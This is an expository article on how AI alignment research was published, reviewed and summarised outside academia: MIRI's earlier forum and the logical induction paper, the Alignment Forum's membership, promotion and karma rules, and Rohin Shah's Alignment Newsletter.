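# The AI Alignment Forum and the Alignment Newsletter as research infrastructure outside academia

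## How alignment researchers published before 2018

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Since 2018 much of it has appeared first on the AI Alignment Forum (the Forum), a members' website that opened in beta in July 2018 and launched that October. The Alignment Newsletter, which became public in April 2018, covered the same field by email. Its author, Rohin Shah, summarised new papers and posts and added opinions on them. Both served purposes that journals, conferences and literature reviews serve in other fields. Judging how well they did so requires a standard and some knowledge of what researchers had before.

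### The field and its institutions

At the launch, the Forum's founders estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field. Estimates for earlier years are less reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 600 full-time technical researchers for 2025 and about 50 for 2015. The 2015 figure is based on the assumption that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, and the post's author has since agreed that it is too high. A commenter who was around at the time would have guessed 30 at most.

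Five institutions appear repeatedly in alignment research from before 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, began in 2000 as a group that mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI, and turned to full-time technical research only in 2013. By 2016 it had a budget of about $2 million a year and worked mostly on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and reason about itself. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked on both technical research and strategy. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how machines could learn what people want. OpenAI and DeepMind, which build AI, had safety researchers who worked with the machine learning methods of the time. Because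 FHI and CHAI were part of universities, "outside academia" describes where the research was published more accurately than who did it.

### Six jobs of a publishing system

Scientists rely on their publishing system for six things. It certifies work by having someone competent check it before others have to trust it. It distributes the work and archives it so that a reader decades later can find the same text. It indexes the work by author, subject and citation, which lets people find papers they have never heard of. It gives the author feedback. It also assigns credit, which hiring committees and funders use to decide who gets jobs and money.

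Peer review certifies research and sometimes provides useful feedback. A journal editor sends a manuscript to two or three experts, usually anonymous, who recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. Each round takes months, and a paper may go through several. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences instead. The best known (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) take submissions once a year by a fixed deadline, send each paper to several referees, decide within a few months and reject most papers. The main text has to fit in roughly eight to ten pages, and referees look for a method and a result.

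A preprint is a paper that its author posts on a public server without waiting for peer review. On arXiv, the main server for mathematics and computer science, moderators check that a submission looks like a paper and belongs to its subject, but not whether it is right. Posting there distributes and archives a paper within days. By 2017 machine-learning researchers commonly posted a preprint at once and sent the same paper to a conference for certification and credit. Alignment had no journal of its own (researchers would propose one in 2021), so alignment researchers who wanted a paper certified had to persuade referees from some other field.

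### Where the work appeared

MIRI published technical reports on its own website and announced new work in a newsletter. The October 2016 issue lists four new posts on the institute's research forum and two outside blogs that had discussed its latest paper. The newsletter was a kind of index, though it mostly covered work connected to MIRI.

LessWrong, a group blog about human reasoning that anyone could join, hosted some of the early discussion of decision theory for AI. Academics who followed links there asked why the mathematics shared a site with posts on polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. Some contributors also used a closed email group on decision theory, where discussion stayed on topic but outsiders could not read it. Paul Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and later joined OpenAI, wrote essays on his personal blog, ai-alignment.com. The laboratories also had blogs, which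 they used mostly to present papers. Researchers posted the papers themselves to arXiv and, when the work was similar enough to machine learning, presented them at conferences.

MIRI built the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (agentfoundations.org) for part of this work. A few invited members began using the site in 2014, and MIRI announced its public launch on 18 March 2015 in *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*. The scope, which Patrick LaVictoire described in *Welcome new contributors*, covered decision theory, reasoning about unproved mathematical facts, systems that model or modify themselves, systems that accept correction, and the learning of human values. General machine learning news, effective altruism and "non-technical philosophizing" were off topic.

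Anyone could read the site. Members, who joined by invitation, could post, comment and give Likes. Under the rules drafted for the launch, an outsider who signed in with a Facebook account could submit only a link to work elsewhere, and at first only members could see it. One Like from a member allowed other members to reply. Two Likes made the link public, and an outsider whose links led to good original work could expect an invitation to join. The organisers had taken advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians with its own tiers. Two Likes were a very light form of certification, since they showed only that two members found the link worth reading. Likes also came without reasons, and an outsider whose link received none was not told why.

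When the site launched, its welcome post excluded anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise. A reader objected, in the discussion under *New forum for MIRI research*, that this could exclude the pre-formal exploration that formal work grows out of, and might encourage "cargo cult formalization", or mathematics done for appearance. The organisers rewrote the passage. Three years later, Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team described other faults in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. He wrote that the site was difficult to maintain, made it harder to bring in new researchers, and served a single paradigm when people in different paradigms needed to talk to each other. The Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018, with a beta on 10 July and a launch on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*.

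### Work without a venue

Conferences would have rejected some alignment work regardless of its quality. An informal argument about how a very capable system might behave contains no theorem or experiment for a referee to check. A definition with a conjecture and two failed proofs would interest a colleague but not a journal. MIRI wanted to reason about highly advanced AI systems "before they exist", as the description of Critch's talk *Logical induction* (2016) puts it, and researchers can't run benchmarks on systems that don't exist yet. Philosophy journals could be just as difficult to publish in. Stuart Armstrong of FHI submitted a paper on anthropic reasoning (how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer) to seven of them in turn, revising it for those that asked. All seven rejected it, and the referees disagreed about what was wrong with it.

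The best-documented case is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four MIRI colleagues, though it is unusual because the paper was formal and finished. It addresses a gap in probability theory. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since any statement implies a true one. Probability theory requires that when A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian reasoner must therefore be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, so the theory can't represent a reasoner who hasn't yet worked out the digit.

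The remedy in "Logical Induction" is to treat beliefs as market prices. Each sentence φ becomes a share that pays $1 if φ is true, and a price of 50 cents on day *n* means that the reasoner gives φ a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover releases growing sets of proved sentences. A trader is any procedure that looks at the day's prices and decides what to buy and sell. Its holdings have a possible value for each assignment of true and false that fits what the prover has released so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have no upper limit but never fall below some fixed floor. A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it.

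The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover, and many good properties follow from the criterion. For example, prices converge, because if the price of φ swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could profit without limit by buying low and selling high, which the criterion forbids. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

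*Logical Induction* had no obvious venue, since it draws on logic, probability, complexity theory and philosophy. It was also about 130 pages long, according to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in *Stuff That's Happened*. The algorithm is "theoretical rather than practical", as MIRI put it in its announcement, *New paper* (2016), so there were no experiments to show a machine-learning referee. MIRI put the paper on its own site and on arXiv, and it also appeared on the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, a report server for complexity theorists. MIRI warned that there were "undoubtedly still a number of bugs" and gave an email address for reporting errors. Public comment came on blogs, from Aaronson and from Qiaochu Yuan, who wrote *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) for a mathematics group blog.

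A version did appear at TARK 2017, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by the same five authors, omits every proof "due to space considerations" and refers the reader to the long paper, which had no conference approval.

### A funder's substitute for referees

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had to evaluate MIRI's research to decide whether to fund it. It found that few people had the right context to judge the work, which often belonged to no academic subfield. It asked seven computer science professors, one graduate student and four of its own technical advisers to assess papers that MIRI had chosen as noteworthy. One paper had only one outside reviewer because so few people had the right background. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda.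 The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000, whereas a grant aimed at maximal growth would have been about $1.5 million a year.

Logical induction largely escaped this panel. MIRI had not written it up and asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

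Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) made the assessments of the finished papers public, which few journals do. MIRI's director, Nate Soares (2016), called them "a very valuable record" and answered them. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for. The reviews therefore could not show whether the work needed context that no outside referee had or was weaker than MIRI believed, since MIRI expected the same verdict in either case.

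In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the funder gave two main reasons for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a highly regarded machine-learning researcher, though the funder published neither the researcher's name nor the review. The second was that, having made more grants in the area, it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical. The review certified the work in a sense, but it served one grant decision and gave little help to readers who wanted to know whether the theorems held.

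The field was so small that independence was also a problem. In *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, which reviewed the research of 2016, the pseudonymous donor Larks found the funder's disclosures "painful to read" and remarked that analysts would not normally live in the same house as their subjects.

### What a researcher of 2017 could not do

No index covered forum posts, personal blogs, technical reports and preprints together, so nobody could find everything. Larks, who had seen nobody else try to compare the organisations' output, covered published articles and left out blog posts because there were already "a lot of rabbit holes". Leaving out blog posts affected how research was credited. When a donor asked for MIRI's top achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to a batch of posts on agentfoundations.org, and the donor declined to review them until they reached arXiv.

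Even the amount of work published is uncertain. A comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gives a second-hand figure of fewer than 20 new forum posts and preprints in 2017, compared with more than 400 in 2022. The 2017 figure is hard to reconcile with a single issue of MIRI's newsletter from autumn 2016, which included four forum posts. The low number probably reflects how much later researchers managed to collect as well as how much people wrote.

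Getting expert comment depended on whom a researcher happened to know. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls posting on LessWrong in June 2013 and, that December, describing a proposal to Abram Demski, whom he took for just a smart person at the local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem, and he had a better proposal. Feedback became easier to get once Garrabrant was part of the research community. A MIRI workshop in May 2015 scheduled time for writing posts for agentfoundations.org, and MIRI credits the site with early work towards logical induction. Without such a meetup, a researcher with the same idea would have had to rely on LessWrong's comment section or on a link submitted to agentfoundations.org, which needed two Likes.

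Authors also could not tell what readers already knew. The literature was spread over half a dozen sites and a private mailing list, so each post had to explain its background again or lose part of its audience. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI gave this as a reason for starting the agent foundations site. Several results had gone unwritten, Fallenstein said, because a stand-alone report also needed motivation and context, which were harder to write than the mathematics.

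## How the Alignment Forum admitted, published and ranked research from 2018

Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock of the LessWrong team built the Alignment Forum to bring this scattered discussion onto one site. They reused LessWrong's software and had help from MIRI, whose Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum the new site would replace. They also had support from three individuals, from a small-grants programme called EA Grants, and from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists research groups. Arnold announced the beta on 10 July 2018. It began as a closed test, and an open beta of about two months followed. On 29 October, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) presented the finished site to MIRI's readers.

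The founders had considered starting something more conventional, and wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference. They now expected review to be faster and more comprehensive on an online forum, which would help researchers with quite different approaches, in many organisations, agree on standards. The team expanded on this argument in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), noting that a forum post appears immediately, that anyone can link to it, and that readers rate its quality. The team called this rating "peer review", and the quotation marks are theirs.

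The quotation marks are fair, because votes on a forum come from whoever opened the post rather than from referees chosen by an editor, and they come without reasons. A comment can be as probing as any referee's report, but nobody has to write one. The founders were plainly right that review would be faster, but whether it would also be more comprehensive depended on who joined and how carefully they read.

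### The opening sequences

Newcomers in 2018 had little to start from, so the team arranged for researchers to produce three sequences, which are sets of posts meant to be read in order. The Forum published about one post a day from these sequences over the following weeks.

*Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, as all real machines are. Standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside its environment. The first post came out on launch day, and MIRI offered a shorter illustrated version alongside it. In *Iterated Amplification*, Paul Christiano described a way to train AI on tasks that a person could not judge unaided. The person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current system, a new system learns to imitate the team, and the process repeats with that system.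 Rohin Shah, then at CHAI, wrote and compiled *Value Learning*, on whether a machine could work out what people want and whether it would be safe to build one that acted on the answer. The choice of authors suited Arnold's aim of getting researchers from different paradigms to talk to each other.

The introductions soon became dated. In 2021 the team still recommended all three, and had added *AGI Safety from First Principles* by Richard Ngo. One reader who discovered the field late that year started at the top of the list, with *Embedded Agency*, and found it a confusing introduction. A later commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. An administrator agreed and offered to use any replacement paragraph someone sent in. Shah, who had written one of the sequences, estimated in 2020 that the Forum had improved the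 field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

### How a text reached the Forum

Only members could post and comment on the Forum directly. It launched with 50 to 100 members, the same number of people the founders estimated were working in the field. During the beta, a few administrators issued the invitations. The team then planned to share that power with one moderator each from CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, who would know the researchers better than the site's designers did. Outsiders could fill in an application form. The software also recommended people to the moderators if members often promoted their contributions and gave them a lot of karma (the score that posts, comments and users earn from votes).

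Everyone else took part through LessWrong. The two sites share accounts, and the software copies, or "crossposts", every Forum post and comment to LessWrong, where anyone can reply. A reply written on LessWrong appears only there unless someone promotes it, which adds it to the Forum as well. Visitors to the Forum therefore see only what members wrote or someone promoted. Authors keep control of a promoted text and can answer members' comments on it.

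Habryka announced that any member could promote any post or comment, but in practice, at least for a while, only eight moderators could promote posts, and other members could suggest them. Any member could promote a comment, and the software did so automatically when a member replied to it from the Forum. One contributor, who had a single promoted post, asked whether the moderators had read and rejected three others that seemed more relevant, or had never looked at them. The site team thought it more likely that they had never looked, and one moderator admitted to promoting posts haphazardly. Readers could therefore infer from a promotion that at least one informed person had thought the text worthwhile, but could infer very little from the lack of one.

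Some LessWrong users disliked the arrangement from the start. Forum posts and the scores members gave them carried the Greek letter omega, so every reader could see who had been admitted. In the comments on Arnold's announcement, one user called this "explicit status stratification" and asked the team to "at least hide our lack of worth from us". Another reader later went through the member list and thought it represented one school of thought better than it represented the field.

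Mathematicians had a more practical problem with the beta's editor. On the old site, a post was plain text with formulas in LaTeX, the language they used to typeset papers, so they could draft it elsewhere and paste it in. The new editor stored each formula as an object. If an author edited a copy of a formula, the original changed too, and the author found out only after saving. One researcher wrote that this "made me doubt my sanity for a moment". The team added LaTeX support to its plain-text editor, which let authors work much as they had before.

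### Karma and the weight of a vote

The Forum's karma is separate from LessWrong's. A post on the Forum shows only its Forum score. On LessWrong, the same post shows a main score that combines votes from both sites, with the Forum score beside it in smaller type.

*Vote Strength*, a LessWrong help page by the developer jimrandomh and others, explains how votes are weighted. A single click gives a normal vote, worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. Holding the button down gives a strong vote, which starts at 1 point and rises with the voter's karma to 2 points at 10 karma, 3 at 100, 4 at 250, 6 at 1,000, 9 at 10,000, 13 at 100,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. Above 100 karma, each increase of about tenfold adds three or four points. One user recalled that the team had introduced the weights partly to stop a wave of new users from swamping the site and its culture.

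These thresholds are for LessWrong karma. People vote on the Forum with their Forum karma, but the same scale probably applies, because the Forum's FAQ refers readers to LessWrong's FAQ for questions about voting.

Suppose a newcomer to LessWrong comments on the copy of a member's post there, pointing out a gap in a proof. The comment doesn't appear on the Forum until a member who finds it useful promotes it. Another member, with 1,500 Forum karma, then gives it a normal vote worth 2 points, and a third, with 300, gives it a strong vote worth 4. These votes raise both the comment's Forum score and the newcomer's Forum karma by 6.

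The newcomer can now vote on Forum posts and comments. With less than 10 Forum karma, even a strong vote adds only 1 point, a quarter of what the member with 300 karma can add. The newcomer still isn't a member and can't start a new post on the Forum. Any further comment on someone else's work must again start on LessWrong and wait for promotion. More people could vote than post, but most of the voting weight belonged to people whose earlier work other Forum voters had liked.

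### What the first members wanted to read

During the beta, the team surveyed the people it had invited, and 34 replied. The team asked them to imagine a forum with one post a day and rate how often they would like to see each type of content. A rating of 1 meant once a year, 2 meant once every three or four months, 3 meant once every month or two, 4 meant once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts. The team reprinted the results in *Welcome & FAQ!*.

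| Type of content | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| New theoretical alignment research, typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning alignment research, typical of OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal work with a doubtful or indirect link to alignment | 3.5 |
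| Informal discussion of core background questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Typical forecasting of advanced AI | 2.2 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

With only 34 respondents, the gap between the ratings for theory and machine learning means little. The 4.1 rating for informal discussion of methods is more interesting, because the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum had excluded both general machine learning news and non-technical philosophy. The people invited to its successor, the Alignment Forum, wanted to argue about which research agendas made sense almost as much as they wanted results.

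Forecasting did better in practice than the survey suggests. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, about whether companies could quickly build much larger models than they had so far, was one of three highly voted posts the team had singled out by 2021. The survey item covered only forecasting without unusual relevance to alignment, so a respondent could have rated it low and still voted for that post.

Respondents also rated whether the link with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The mean was 3.7, the median was 3, and only one person answered below 3, so the link put off few of the researchers who replied. The survey missed academics whom nobody had thought to invite, and the later dispute centred on them.

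Finally, respondents predicted how much they would write, and their answers added up to 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day. The 2021 FAQ gives about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in nearly three years, or roughly 1.8 posts and 8 comments a day. Comments exceeded the forecast by more than posts did, which is encouraging because the site's main claimed advantage over a blog was that experts would respond.

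The comparison makes the Forum look somewhat better than it should. The forecast covered the output of 34 people, but several hundred had contributed by 2021, so the original 34 may have written no more than they predicted. The 2021 totals may also include older material, because the team imported everything from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and copied over some LessWrong posts for the beta. The team did not say how many posts these were or whether the totals include them.

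A rough calculation suggests that imports account for only part of the difference. To bring the rate down to 0.99 posts a day, about 900 of the 2,000 posts would have to be imports. MIRI's October 2016 newsletter included four posts from the old site, and at four a month the site would have accumulated fewer than 200 by the time it closed. Even if 400 posts were imports, the Forum would have published about 1.5 new posts a day.

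Publication was also uneven. During the beta, participants in MIRI's summer programme spent a day writing up their ideas and posted the results together. The organisers had not expected so many posts; a similar day the year before had yielded about two. Participants commented on each other's work less than the organisers had hoped, and readers complained that they couldn't digest all the posts at once.

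### What one would tell a colleague

The founders' rule of thumb was that a thought worth mentioning to someone at a research workshop, or to "a colleague in your lab", was welcome as a post or comment. This threshold was much lower than a conference paper's, so an author could publish a definition without a theorem, an objection to somebody's plan, or a failed idea, without writing a stand-alone report around it. Benja Fallenstein had wanted the same low threshold for the earlier forum, and the Alignment Forum extended it beyond mathematics.

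The team also promised "even higher standards of content quality than LessWrong". It reconciled this with a low threshold for posts by vetting members, which made admission the main check on quality. Members could publish half-formed thoughts without review, but a non-member needed a member or moderator to approve even a polished paper.

### The dispute over admission

Applicants had trouble finding out how those decisions were made. In an early discussion, *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator explained that for some time nobody had been actively paying attention to promotions or new members. The administrator had since gone through old applications and approved three or four people. People usually got in by writing good comments on LessWrong, doing alignment work that the administrator knew and thought well of, or attending an event whose participants received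 membership. One newly approved user asked why they had got in, since others wanted to know.

Peter Hase (2021), a doctoral student, made a more detailed complaint in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. Hase described trying to join while writing a review of interpretability research with Owen Shen, who was already a member. Hase applied twice in 2020 and heard nothing. In December Shen contacted a moderator, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong and having it promoted. The two declined, since Shen could post it on the Forum anyway. Hase applied a third time and again got no answer. Hase did not learn how people normally became members until April 2021, about six months after first applying.

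The finished review, which summarised 70 papers, was posted from Shen's account. Hase was listed as a co-author but could not answer comments on the Forum. When Shen asked again about membership, a moderator refused and then said nobody was currently responsible for admissions.

Hase thought the Forum was losing useful contributors, and worried about how the rest of the AI field would react. Candidates for professorships still avoided talking about long-term AI safety, Hase wrote, because doing so could keep them from getting the job. Academics who learned that the main forum for AI safety was closed to them might take the subject even less seriously. Having to go through LessWrong made this worse, since newcomers saw it as a site about rationality, and Scott Alexander, whose essays it featured prominently, had become controversial.

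The head of the LessWrong team apologised and said that the co-author problem was a bug. The team had never replied to application forms, but used the information in them for occasional rounds of invitations. Members could promote other people's work as well as post their own, so they also acted as curators. Most people with posts on the Forum were not members.

The team had several reasons for keeping membership closed. Almost all the researchers it had consulted before the launch said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because the quality of open forums was so low. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular readers, and many of the researchers the team most wanted already visited LessWrong. The team also feared that a conventional submission queue would make people angry, since an author might spend dozens of hours on a post, wait days without a response,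 and then hear that it had been rejected. The team estimated that giving reasons for every decision would occupy two or three people full time.

Hase asked whether their own record was good enough, and was told it was not without further highly relevant papers or excellent references. The head of the team added that the moderators might have a blind spot. Interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science venues, so the moderators saw less of their work than of agent foundations. This seems a more serious weakness than unanswered forms. Arnold had wanted a site that brought different paradigms together, but a rule based on personal trust favoured the paradigms that the moderators already read.

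Part of the disagreement was about the word "closed". Hase meant that a stranger could not reliably join the conversation, and said that getting a safety paper into an AI conference and discussing it there had been easier than getting the review onto the Forum. The head of the team was thinking of the quality of what visitors saw. Anyone could comment on LessWrong and get an answer, which is hard with a journal article, and membership was more like a seat on a conference committee than having a paper accepted. Shah observed that the Forum resembled researchers' conversations at a conference, which are usually private. Academics, however, would compare it with the published proceedings, to which anyone can submit. Hase's review was very close to a publishable survey article, so the academics' comparison was better in this case.

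Even some regular users had misunderstood the system. One member had never noticed the FAQ, and a long-standing user hadn't known that comments were regularly moved over from LessWrong. Logged-out visitors to the Forum saw an empty comment box. If non-members wrote a comment, pressed submit and then logged in, the box and their text disappeared, which the team also called a bug.

One of the Forum's designers conceded that the system was not working. The designers had found it hard to say in advance who would make a suitable member, so they set a very high, opaque standard and tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. This designer still worried that comments would get worse if the Forum opened up, and thought that opening a forum later would be much easier than closing one.

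In August 2021, the team changed the rules to let anyone submit a post or comment on the Forum itself. Each submission appeared immediately on LessWrong, where people could read and discuss it. An administrator could follow the discussion before deciding, within three days, whether to accept the submission to the Forum. Rejected authors received at least a one-sentence explanation, which Hase had suggested as a reasonable minimum.

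Membership stayed closed. According to the FAQ, there were 50 to 100 members, as in 2018, and even people who did excellent alignment work professionally might not qualify. The forum was likely to offer someone membership only after several existing members had become excited about their work. A board of representatives from the main research organisations and some independent members oversaw major decisions.

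### The Forum up to 2026

The FAQ still gives these rules and the 2021 totals, although the field has grown. The membership had once been nearly as large as the field, but it was a small part of the estimated total of about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025.

The LessWrong team also had doubts about the Forum's role. In 2021 it hoped the site would be "the archive and library of the field". Around 2023 the team's head said the Forum had never been intended as the central place for all alignment discussion. When the Forum was founded, nearly everyone in the field had read the essays on reasoning that LessWrong grew out of, but this was no longer true. The team considered renaming the Forum, closing it and leaving the job to someone else, or starting a broader one.

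The Alignment Forum was slow to admit, publish and rank research, and its basic arrangement survived. LessWrong still shows the Forum's label and a separate omega score on pages such as *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, where the researcher has posted short notes since 2020.

In 2025 LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors as in previous years, and about 65% more visits and page views. New submissions more than tripled, but a large share were AI-generated texts that broke the site's rules, and the moderators had to rebuild their tools to cope. Outsiders' work reaches the Forum mainly because someone notices it on LessWrong, so more bad submissions there also make promotion to the Forum harder.

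Both sites now depend on Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that the LessWrong team became, for funding. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. Many institutional funders later reduced or ended their support, for what Lightcone describes as political or institutional reasons, and Lightcone turned to private donors. In 2025, its projects other than its Berkeley conference campus used about $1.7 million in donations. These figures do not show the Forum's share separately from LessWrong's.

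Lightcone Infrastructure asked for $2 million to keep operating through 2026. It warned that with less than $1.4 million it would probably shut down, although it would try to find a home for LessWrong's content. By June 2026 the donation page for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155, about $57,000 above the shutdown threshold.

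## How the Alignment Newsletter was made and what it was worth in its first year, 2018–2019

The Forum gave alignment researchers one place to post, but it also gave them more to read, and machine-learning papers still appeared on arXiv and at conferences. Rohin Shah had started sorting alignment reading for his colleagues a few months before the Forum launched in October 2018. By then, his summaries had about 650 subscribers.

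### A reading list at CHAI

Shah was a PhD student at CHAI when someone at one of its seminars suggested that members take turns finding new papers and sending them to each other. He already collected papers for himself, so he offered to do it for everyone. He also wrote summaries for his own notes, and adding a short one to each link, with a line on who should read the paper, would save his colleagues more time.

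He ran the list inside CHAI for almost two months before letting anyone else subscribe. By the fourth issue he had found that he couldn't summarise everything he came across, so he included some links without summaries and sorted the items into more categories. He explained the wait in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). People are willing to try only so many new things, he wrote, and every new project uses up some of that willingness. If a few alignment newsletters had already started and then stopped, readers would have expected his to stop too. For the same reason, he privately committed to continuing for at least six months, provided that most people still found the newsletter useful.

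The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018 to Shah and one test recipient. Shah then announced the newsletter, and it had 141 subscribers by the second issue a week later.

### Making an issue

Shah found material through blogs, other newsletters, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website that recommended new arXiv papers. By the spring of 2019, Twitter had begun to show him attention-grabbing posts instead of academic ones, although he tried not to click on them. Arxiv Sanity, his main source of academic work, had also nearly stopped recommending anything useful, and he didn't know why. The newsletter's coverage of academic papers therefore depended partly on two recommendation systems that nobody in alignment controlled.

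Shah told a reader that he could usually decide in about five minutes whether something belonged in the newsletter, and that reading and summarising it took longer. At first he wrote just enough to help researchers decide whether to read a paper. His summaries later grew longer, and he intended some of them to replace the paper for anyone who didn't need the details. For a typical paper, he wanted his summary to be more useful than the abstract, introduction and conclusion together.

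Many summaries were followed by an opinion, which Shah considered probably the newsletter's key feature. He thought that many papers and posts were written to look impressive, and that even honest authors believe their own ideas matter, or they wouldn't have written them up. A researcher who had not done the work could therefore give readers a better sense of its importance. Shah also summarised his own posts, to which this reasoning didn't apply, and he admitted that he had no easy solution.

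Before the first public issue, Shah replaced a long Google document with a spreadsheet in which each item had its own row. A script turned the new rows into the week's email. He told readers to think of him as the maintainer of a giant spreadsheet who also sent out a weekly list of changes. The spreadsheet later became a tool for literature searches. Because Shah had written the script himself, he could adapt it. When Richard Ngo volunteered to write summaries in September 2018, Shah added a column for the summariser's name and changed a few lines of code. Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. The script stopped with an error if a row had an opinion but no summary, or an unrecognised summariser. Shah later added a tag that linked automatically to earlier entries, and was embarrassed that he had copied the links by hand for so long.

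*Alignment Newsletter #38*, the Christmas issue of 2018, has a typical entry on a post by Ben Garfinkel. It gives the title, "Reinterpreting 'AI and Compute'", Garfinkel's name in brackets, and a four-sentence summary. OpenAI had found that the computing power used in the most expensive AI projects was doubling about every three months. Many people would conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, would arrive sooner than they had thought. Garfinkel pointed out that the data could also support the opposite conclusion. If computing power had grown surprisingly fast, then each unit of it had produced less progress than people had assumed. Since growth at that speed can't continue for decades, progress should slow down.

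Next, under the label "Rohin's opinion", Shah explained when each conclusion follows. Some forecasters assume that AGI needs a fixed amount of computing power, perhaps estimated from the human brain, so faster growth in computing power brings their predicted date closer. Others extrapolate from how quickly AI has improved. Their forecasts don't use computing power directly, so the data should hardly change them, and if anything should push the date back for Garfinkel's reasons. The opinion therefore gave readers the assumption on which the disagreement depended, which they couldn't get from the summary.

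The entry ends with a "Read more" link to OpenAI's original analysis. Shah had put the analysis among the issue's highlights, so its title appears again under "Forecasting", with a pointer back to the summary. This layout let readers with little time stop after the highlights and specialists go straight to their own heading.

The newsletter was less useful for agent foundations than for some other topics. In the Christmas issue, the agent foundations section lists only two posts by Stuart Armstrong, with no summary or opinion. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, also gave only links for both items under that heading. He acknowledged in the retrospective that he often skipped good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. This was a serious gap, because the Forum's first members most wanted to read theoretical work.

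### The edition that only CHAI read

Shah decided at the start not to publish strong criticism of any particular piece of research. The script produced two versions of each issue, one for CHAI that included his strong criticisms and one for the public that left them out.

He gave three reasons in the retrospective. First, his criticisms were often too strong or rested on a misunderstanding. When he had a negative impression of a paper or research agenda, he put about 90% probability on his impression improving if he talked to the authors. Second, he worried about information cascades, in which a belief spreads because people treat others' acceptance of it as evidence. The newsletter probably shaped the views of many people in the field, so he preferred to present views he disagreed with as well as he could rather than attack what would inevitably be a caricature. Third, he didn't want to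 alienate people, even with accurate criticism.

The 90% figure is a prediction about Shah's own reactions, and it supports the policy less well than it seems to. Authors know more about why their approach might work than they write down, so talking to them would often correct a real mistake. But most subscribers would never have that conversation, and if a paper seemed unconvincing until its author explained it in person, they would have benefited from knowing that. Opinions may also improve after a conversation because it is harder to think badly of work while talking to its author.

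Shah himself saw drawbacks to the policy. Since he wasn't saying everything he believed, he was more likely to say something false by accident or to leave readers with the wrong impression. The policy also limited disagreement, which is one of the main ways researchers make progress, because it exposes confusion and lets people combine what they know. He accepted this second drawback because he thought the progress could happen elsewhere, and he voiced stronger disagreements on the Forum, in messages, in person and in CHAI's edition. He also expected to lose some readers, since arguments are more fun to read than dry summaries, but was not sure whether that was bad.

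The public edition still contained plenty of disagreement. In issue 13 Shah wrote of a post by Abram Demski, "I disagree with the post but most likely I don't understand it." In the same issue he found a research agenda by Vadim Kosoy hard to evaluate, because it aimed at a level of rigour that would take longer than he thought the field had. He was blunter in the Christmas issue about a post arguing that computing power can't be what limits AI, because researchers waste so much of it. Shah answered that the waste mostly reflected what academics believed about the value of new ideas. He expected researchers working on the big unsolved problems to use efficient methods where they could find them, as in the tuning of the Go program AlphaGo.

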